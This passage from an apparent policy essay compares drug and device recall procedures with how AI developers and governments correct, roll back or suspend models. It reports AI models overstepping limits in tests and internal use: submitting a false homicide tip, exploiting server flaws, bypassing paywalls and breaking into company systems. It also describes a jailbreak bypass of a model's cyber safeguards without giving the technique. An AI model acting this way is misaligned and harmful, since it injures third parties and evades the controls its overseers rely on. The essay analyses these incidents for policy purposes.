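The Class I average of 632 business days is about two and a half years. It leaves out the 252 Class I recalls that the FDA had not yet terminated, and will probably rise as the FDA closes the slower ones. Part of the delay is paperwork, since Class I recalls waited an average of 263 business days for termination after the manufacturer had declared them complete. Overall, the FDA missed its three-month target in 74% of cases, even though GAO counted three months as 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months.

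An open recall may therefore concern a device that the manufacturer repaired long ago. One group told GAO that patients might see an open recall, assume the device is still faulty, and choose a less helpful treatment. Newberger and colleagues add that an open recall can worry a company that wants to buy the manufacturer.

More seriously, the FDA often skips its audit checks because it lacks the staff, as GAO reported. The agency began hiring three more recall staff and arranged for a contractor, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped both. Craven (2026) reported in *MedCon* that by April 2026 the FDA was hiring again but still missing its targets for terminating recalls. Anne Reid, an FDA official, told a conference that Class I recalls, which take the most work to monitor, had risen by 232% between 2020 and 2025.

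### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Besides notifying customers, device makers have to report to regulators, and large AI developers now have some similar duties. The table shows these duties as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | A correction or removal to reduce a health risk | 10 working days after it starts | In force |
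| EU device rules | A serious incident | 2 days for a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health, 15 for others | In force |
| EU device rules | A field safety corrective action | Before it starts, except in urgent cases | In force |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
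| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

Article 55 covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health and certain other incidents.

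These deadlines resemble those for devices, but the rules for AI models have two gaps. First, the three laws on AI models are triggered by incidents, so they don't require a developer to tell anyone when it rolls back a dangerous version that hasn't yet caused a reportable incident. The US device deadline runs from the start of a correction, so the FDA learns what the firm is doing about the fault. Second, the AI rules in the table cover reports to authorities, and none of them requires a letter to users.

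### What AI developers tell the people affected

OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT over the previous year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. It admitted that its release notes had not explained the changes well enough and promised that future announcements would include known limitations.

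OpenAI's account of 2 May contains much of what belongs in a recall letter. It identifies the update, gives the dates and describes the hazard with little understatement. But it offers no instructions to people who had already taken the model's advice. A useful notice might have told them to be sceptical of any encouragement the model gave them between 24 and 29 April, and to speak to a doctor if they had stopped taking medication. Because a blog post mainly reaches people who follow AI news, the notice would also have gone directly to the users who had talked to the faulty version. OpenAI could presumably identify them from its records.

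Users may not learn about a restriction either. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that limited its use for developing frontier language models, and users couldn't see when the safeguards were active. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised after complaints and made them visible. Earlier that year, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made it perform worse. If an AI company doesn't disclose a change, a customer whose software starts to fail may spend days looking for the fault in their own code.

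A notice to users would not help people harmed by a model they never used. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's tip form as if it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, so the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them.

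Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). Landymore writes that the company informed the police on 8 October, but CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives 7 October, which fits Fortune's account. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, with 72 passing before Anthropic noticed the tip and another 9 before it told the police.

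The tip probably would not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York. If it had, 9 days would have met California's deadline and missed New York's. Both deadlines start only after the developer knows about the incident, so neither would have affected the first 72 days. A shorter reporting deadline would therefore have made little difference, but better monitoring could have saved more than two months.

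On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the wider group of incidents that included the tip. In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data that normally required a fee. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Device makers rarely face this problem, because an attacker can do little with the name of a hospital that has a faulty pump.

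Finding everyone affected can be difficult. In an earlier group of incidents, Claude broke into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and that in August staff found a fourth case, from January, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other cases as severe as those four.

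Few device makers could search their products' entire history like this. But Anthropic discovered the false police tip nineteen days after publishing that result. The search may not have covered the tip, or may have covered it without counting it, because Anthropic considers such cases much less severe. Anyone relying on such a search needs to know what it was meant to find as well as how many transcripts it covered.

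### Reaching every user of a hosted model

Correcting every copy is much easier with a hosted model than with a drug or device, because the correction can reach all users even if hardly any of them see the notice. When OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in ChatGPT, users didn't have to read a letter or install anything. Philips, by contrast, had to find each patient and then repair or replace the machine.

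A rollback or a new system prompt reaches only users who get the model through a channel the developer controls. Business customers who connect to a model directly usually write their own system prompts, so a new prompt in the developer's consumer app doesn't affect them. A rollback of the default version doesn't reach customers on a pinned snapshot, and a cloud reseller such as Amazon may switch versions on its own schedule.

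The table shows how far typical corrections reach.

| Correction | Developer's own app | Direct customers on the default version | Direct customers on a pinned snapshot | Reseller's customers | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt in the app | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| New safety classifier | Yes | If the developer applies it there | If the developer applies it there | If the reseller's service uses it | No |
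| Rollback of the default version | Yes | Yes | No | Once the reseller switches | No |
| Shutdown of a faulty version | Yes | Yes | Yes, but their software may fail | Once the reseller shuts it down | No |

Warnings must also pass through companies that build products on the model. A company that offers a legal assistant based on Claude may not tell its clients which model or version it uses. If the model has been inventing court cases, the developer can correct it centrally, but only the company can tell its clients to recheck old documents. The developer's notice to direct customers would therefore need to ask them to pass the warning on, as a recall letter does.

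Developers and resellers would also need to know who their customers are. Ansari reviews proposals for cloud companies to identify customers and keep records, as banks do. Most of these proposals concern training models, where a few large customers book computers for long periods. Ansari argues that identifying customers and keeping records is harder for deployed models, which receive huge numbers of small requests, many from other software, and that monitoring individual requests intrudes further on users' privacy. To send a recall notice, however, a company would need only a list of which customers used which version and when, so it would not have to read anyone's conversations.

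Ansari also assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial services. That is encouraging for recalls, but the assessment assumes that the company between the developer and the user cooperates. A dishonest company could misreport which model it is running, and Ansari found no measure adequate against one with the resources of a state. A developer that asks resellers to confirm a rollback should therefore also send test requests through their services.

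### Weights that people have downloaded

On 15 April 2024 a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of language models whose weights anyone could download. The team took them down within about a day, saying it had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing required before release. People had already copied the weights, and some re-uploaded them elsewhere. The published versions carried the irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone with a copy could lawfully keep using and sharing it.

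Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because of a missing test, though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. A drug firm might similarly recall a batch that it had shipped without inspecting. But the firm could recover some of the tablets, and the rest would eventually expire. Copies of a model's weights don't expire, and people stop using them mainly when better models arrive.

Google's removal of Gemma was narrower. In October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, one of Google's open-weight models, had invented a rape allegation against her and supported it with links to articles that didn't exist. At the end of that month, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said that Gemma was meant for developers and that non-developers had been using it in AI Studio to ask factual questions. Developers could still use the model through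 Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download the weights.

The removal fit the problem as Google described it, because it closed the channel through which ordinary users were likely to see the false claims. But it did not correct the model, so a developer who put Gemma into a public chatbot could still expose users to the same false claims. That developer would have learned of the problem mainly from the news.

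Developers can do a little more for downloaded copies. They can publish a corrected version, put a warning on the download page and ask websites to remove the old files. A website can find exact copies by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so this method misses versions that someone has trained further or compressed to run on a laptop.

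How much a notice achieves depends on whether the people with copies want the correction. A company whose chatbot defames people has good reason to install a better version, but someone using a model to plan an attack would ignore the notice or take it as confirmation that the model is useful. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards after its release, and that there may then be no way to fix the problem. It recommends testing such models before release on the assumption that the safeguards will fail, and preparing defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Because a recall may not stop the misuse of open weights, most of the protection has to be in place before release.

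### Checking that a patch worked

An FDA effectiveness check verifies that people carried out the instructions, so it would not necessarily have caught the problem with Tandem's first correction. Every customer could have received the letter and installed version 2.7.1, but some customers' batteries were still draining. With a hosted model, the developer carries out the correction, so an effectiveness check would mainly need to establish whether the correction works.

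The developer could begin by confirming which version, prompt and filters are running on each channel, including resellers' services. It would then repeat the tests or conversations in which the model failed. A single good answer proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)^n. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So 300 tests without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 such tests.

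Even that many tests show only how the model handles those particular questions. A developer may have trained the model on the reported failures, or written a filter that recognises their exact wording. The check therefore also needs variants, such as the same request in different words, in another language or late in a long conversation. After the break-ins during testing, Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger evidence that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, although it recognised that real harm had become more likely. If the company's only fix had been to give the model such evidence, this variant would have shown that the fix was inadequate.

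The developer should also run the same tests on the old version. If the old version fails 40 out of 200 tests and the patched one fails 2, the patch has probably reduced the fault substantially. If both fail 2, the tests don't reproduce the fault well enough to show whether the patch did anything.

People outside the company should write some of the tests and keep them secret until the patch is finished, so that the developer can't train the model to pass them. Outsiders may also lead the company to look harder, as when Anthropic found the fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR. For a dangerous jailbreak, the developer can share the details with only a few trusted testers, since publishing the failing prompts would help attackers if the patch didn't work.

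Testers can't anticipate everything that millions of users will try, so the developer also needs to measure how often the fault occurs in real use before and after the patch. It should repeat the measurement over the following weeks, because people will keep looking for new wording that gets past the filter, and a patch that works at first may fail within days. This differs from a drug recall, in which a tablet can't cause any more harm once it has gone back to the manufacturer.

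## When an authority orders the withdrawal

Companies themselves decided on most of the corrective actions described so far, including OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o and Tandem's app updates. If a company refuses to act or acts too slowly, an authority may be able to force it to. Regulators of drugs and devices have had such powers for decades, along with rules on when and how to use them. In June 2026, the US government invoked an export law to force two of Anthropic's models out of use.

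### Ordering the recall of a device

The FDA orders a device recall in two steps. If it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, which is also the threshold for a Class I recall, it can issue a cease distribution and notification order. According to GAO, the manufacturer must then immediately stop distributing the device and tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. The manufacturer can have a hearing, which by law takes place within 10 days. After that, the FDA either cancels the order or amends it to require a recall.

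This sequence lets hospitals stop using a dangerous device while the manufacturer disputes the evidence, and lets the manufacturer make its case before it has to collect or repair anything. By law, the FDA can't order the removal of a device from individual patients, although the order must provide for notifying them. It also can't make hospitals give up a device if it concludes that removal would endanger health more than the fault does. The agency has to give its grounds in the order, and it lists ordered recalls in a weekly public report.

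The FDA's four orders concerned a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. Since 1992 the agency has relied on persuasion, which can be slow. In November 2022 it sent a warning letter asking a firm to take its unapproved diagnostic devices off the market. The firm began a recall only in August 2023, after the agency sent a formal recall request.

### Ordering medicines off the market

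The FDA has no general power to order a drug recall. In 2013 it asked NuVision, a Texas pharmacy that mixed its own medicines, to recall all its sterile products because it doubted they were sterile. NuVision refused, so the agency warned doctors not to use them. The FDA can also go to court to have drugs seized or to stop a firm from making them.

There are two main exceptions. Since 2018 the FDA has been able to order recalls of controlled substances, such as opioids. It can also order the recall of a batch of a biologic, such as a vaccine or gene therapy, if the batch presents an imminent or substantial hazard to public health.

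Withdrawing a drug's approval is a separate power, and the company can normally demand a hearing first. If a drug is an imminent hazard, the health secretary, who oversees the FDA, can suspend its approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. A secretary has used this power only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. The FDA itself can suspend a biologic's licence without a prior hearing if there is a danger to health.

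In the EU, the procedure for withdrawing a medicine depends on who authorised it. National authorities can suspend or revoke an authorisation they granted if the medicine is harmful, doesn't work, or has risks that outweigh its benefits. For medicines authorised for the whole EU, the European Commission decides after the European Medicines Agency gives a scientific opinion. If the danger is urgent, a member state can suspend use of the medicine on its own territory while the review continues.

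### Makena and Elevidys

Makena shows how long the formal route can take. The FDA approved the injection in 2011 under accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on preliminary evidence on the condition that it later confirms the benefit. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo. The difference could easily be due to chance.

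The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. At the hearing two years later, outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. In March 2023 the manufacturer offered to withdraw it voluntarily but wanted time to wind down sales. The FDA refused and withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023. Doctors could prescribe the drug throughout the 30 months between the proposal and the withdrawal.

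European regulators, who could draw on the American trial and the FDA's decision, moved faster with medicines that contained the same active ingredient as Makena. They opened a review in May 2023 and backed suspension in June 2024, citing a possible cancer risk as well as the lack of benefit. In December 2022, two months after the Makena hearing, Congress had simplified the US procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals. A company now gets a written explanation, a meeting and a chance to comment, but no longer a full hearing.

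The FDA got shipments of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, paused within days without issuing an order. Two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and the manufacturer, Sarepta, had already stopped shipments for such patients. A third patient had died in a trial of a related therapy. On Friday 18 July 2025, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused, but on Monday it agreed to a pause that began the next evening. On 28 July, the FDA cleared Sarepta to resume shipments for patients who could walk. In November, the agency removed patients who can't walk from the label and added its strongest type of warning.

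Some of the difference in speed is justified, because Makena's main problem was that it didn't work, while the concern about Elevidys was sudden death. But Makena's manufacturer also got a published case against its drug and a public hearing, while Sarepta got a request. Sarepta could hardly challenge that request in court, because the FDA had not formally decided anything, and it needed the agency's approval for its other products.

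### Why firms seldom wait for an order

The FDA has used its power to order recalls four times since 1990. This doesn't show that the power is useless, because an effective threat would also make orders rare. Suppose a voluntary recall would cost a firm $10 million and an ordered one $40 million, because of extra lawsuits and lost trust. On these costs alone, the firm can expect to save money by recalling voluntarily if it thinks the chance of an order is above 10/40, or 25%. This is the chance of an order *if the firm refuses*, which is hard to estimate from the record because hardly any firm refuses.

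Drugs provide a rough test of how much the threat of a recall order matters. The FDA can't order firms to recall ordinary drugs, but they regularly do so anyway, as they did with valsartan. Product seizures, lawsuits, bad publicity and the need for the agency's goodwill are evidently enough in most cases. The power to order a recall probably matters most with firms that have little goodwill to lose, such as NuVision, and in disputes where someone has to stop using the product before the facts are clear.

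### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers to block help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that government agencies, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

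Researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass. Anthropic later described it as a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. The administration may have tried persuasion first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

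At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring every foreign national from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In a blog post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that had been sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58pm Eastern. The script's next attempt, at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, returned an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

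On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Bove reports over 100 approved companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after almost 19 days.

Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, so the model's weights did not need to change. By Anthropic's account, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not variants of it.

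Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners can test both before release. The company promised to report significant jailbreaks to the government quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

### The government's case

The Commerce Department never published the directive. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the directive's two legal grounds. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require an export licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

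Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the letter was based on a phone call and attributed it to the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. No other department had formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said none had to.

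The government has a reasonable case. The capabilities were real, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than almost any human expert. Mayer Brown concludes that public information about these abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services. Officials may also have had classified evidence. If a bypass did give foreign spies access to such abilities, an order that took effect the same evening would have been worth some disruption.

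Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the bypass. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same, relatively simple vulnerabilities. It complied, but objected that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases, because no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so "hundreds of millions" probably describes how many people could use it, not how many relied on it.

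The 12 June statement mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the demonstration of an exploit, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. Weaker models reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's later tests, which supports the company's argument, but readers of the first statement would have thought the bypass was less serious than it was.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to patch the bypass. His account and Anthropic's can both be true, although Krikorian argues otherwise in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. A company might well decline to patch something it considers trivial. The two sides would then disagree about severity, which they had no agreed scale to measure.

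### Critics of the order

Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accepted that the threat was real but thought the order did little about it. Export controls work best when a capability exists in one place, and comparable models were appearing elsewhere, including Chinese ones that anyone could download. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and an earlier version of Mythos did so in three, a negligible difference with so few attempts. Krikorian also pointed out that defenders lost a useful tool. Firefox's developers had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with help from the earlier Mythos model.

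More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless for similar reasons. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found it "baffling" that the government would loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China while cutting off close allies from these models. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, instead blamed Amodei for frightening Washington about AI.

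Lawyers questioned whether the department had the authority to issue the directive. The department had said in three advisory opinions that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. One Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

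The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing system in practice. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and explicitly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Kessler's testimony supports the think tank's view. When asked how the government would get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The threat of another directive could therefore work much like the FDA's unused recall power. Another developer, OpenAI, had already agreed on 26 June, at the government's request, to launch its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first.

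### The directive compared with a device recall order

The suspension was not a recall by the FDA's definition, because the government didn't accuse Anthropic of selling a product that broke the law. The procedure for ordering a device recall is still a useful standard for judging the suspension. The directive's speed would meet that standard, because the FDA can stop distribution before hearing from the manufacturer too. The administration may also have asked Anthropic to act voluntarily first, as the FDA did with Sarepta.

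To order a recall, the FDA has to find a reasonable probability of serious harm and state its grounds in the order. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the department's concern. The department also published nothing. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such private letters to chip exporters, usually about particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad. Representative Liccardo's office reported that members of Congress asked the department in a letter for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had used. Some secrecy was justified because publishing a working bypass would help attackers, but the department could have published a threshold without describing the technique.

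A device maker would have had a hearing by 22 June. Anthropic met with officials over more than two weeks, which may have been more productive than a hearing. But such meetings have no neutral chair or public record, and the government doesn't have to answer the company's evidence.

The restriction was too broad for the stated fault because it covered all uses of Fable 5, although the bypass concerned only cybersecurity. It was also too narrow, because the same bypass would have worked for an American criminal. The restriction also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. This scope makes more sense if the government was worried about foreigners having such a capable model at all, and the bypass prompted it to act. The FDA must consider whether removing a device from hospitals would do more harm than leaving it there. There is no sign that the department made a similar comparison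 for the companies and allied governments that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems.

**Conditions for return.** The maker of a device under an FDA order can ask in writing for it to end, and the agency has 30 working days to respond. Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences, but the directive ended through negotiation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not tell from this what it would have to do to get an order lifted. An outside body, CAISI, did test the new classifier. Anthropic reports that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is harder to see why the old ones justified a shutdown.

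Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

An authority can stop an AI service quickly and still publish its reasons, as Italy's data protection authority had done three years earlier. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and didn't check users' ages. ChatGPT also gave false information about people. OpenAI could not run the service without processing users' data, so it blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

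The authority didn't hear OpenAI before it acted either, but on 11 April it set out what the company had to do to have the order lifted. The list included a privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check, with most items due by 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it. It didn't have to fix everything first, because the authority gave it until the end of September to put a fuller age-verification system in place.

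Italy and the United States both used laws written for other purposes, and the choice of law determined which faults they could act on. Data protection law suited the privacy complaints but would have been of little use against a model that helped with cyberattacks. Italy's order also applied only in Italy, while the American directive led to the models' removal everywhere because of how Anthropic had to comply with it.

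### Powers under the EU AI Act

Article 79 of the EU's AI Act lets national authorities investigate an AI system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can itself restrict or remove the system. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans outright.

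The Commission is responsible for general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a structured dialogue and make any commitments the developer offers there legally binding. The developer has a right to know the exact grounds and gets at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

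Under Article 93, the Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A recall is far more drastic, but the article sets only the general condition that the request be necessary and appropriate. The article also uses "withdraw" and "recall" for models, although the Act defines both words only for AI systems.

The powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. Under the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments agreed in 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, an authority will find it harder to show that such a system breaks the Act.

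### The US bills of 2026

In August 2026 a group of US senators told the administration that reviewing frontier models properly "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). By December Congress had several proposals, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

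| Bill | Power to stop a model | Who evaluates models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Temporary emergency orders, in the July version | Licensed independent organisations | Revised version published |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Independent organisations | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Government staff inside the companies | Discussion draft |
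| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Not the bill's main subject | Proposed in July |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, comes closest to the FDA's procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding.

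Every order would have to include its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met those conditions. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

The Fable 5 directive would probably have failed this test. The bill sets nearly the same threshold for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, and it counts help with cyberweapons only if that help is not publicly available elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could have gotten the same help from weaker models without the bypass.

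The July version would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Department could have argued that it was acting on a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would get the technology. Fair conditions on these orders do little for developers if officials can still restrict a model under another power that lacks those conditions.

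Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, but none of the three bills would now override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would work more like drug approval, because a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A licence gives the government more control before release, when nobody depends on the model yet. But the government learned of the Fable 5 bypass only after the launch, despite thousands of hours of testing, so a licensing system would still need a procedure for models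 in use.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Representative Jacobs's office, the sponsors promise due process and describe the emergency power as a targeted one for serious and immediate danger.

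Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, while the emergency power would apply almost immediately. So for more than a year, the government could order a halt without the new standards and evaluations in place. That might be a sensible precaution, but it makes the wording of the emergency power especially important, because officials would have little else to guide them.

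The AI Kill Switch Act addresses whether a developer is able to obey a withdrawal order. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed it in July, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The bill would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

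The developer of a hosted model can already shut it down completely, as Anthropic showed in June. But Anthropic had no way to cut off some users and leave the rest connected. Requiring developers to build one might do more to limit the damage of a future order than the ability to shut everything down, though checking nationality reliably would mean collecting identity documents from users. The shutdown requirement would be hardest to meet for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

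Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. That is partly because the government can currently do so much with a private letter. Almost any law that required published grounds and a hearing would make it harder to block a model, even when blocking it was right.

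## Users who depend on the product, and its return

Withdrawing a product can harm people who were using it without trouble. During the 2018 recalls of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, the FDA told patients to keep taking their tablets until a doctor or pharmacist gave them a replacement. It estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated drug every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer. Untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke much sooner. The recalls also made valsartan scarce, so some patients had to switch to a different drug.

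Some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. In April 2019 the FDA warned of withdrawal symptoms, severe pain and suicide among patients physically dependent on opioid painkillers whose doctors had abruptly stopped the drugs or cut the doses. It told doctors to reduce doses gradually. Users may also try to fix a recalled device themselves. After the Philips recall, the FDA told people not to remove the foam from their breathing machines.

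### Withdrawing a drug in stages

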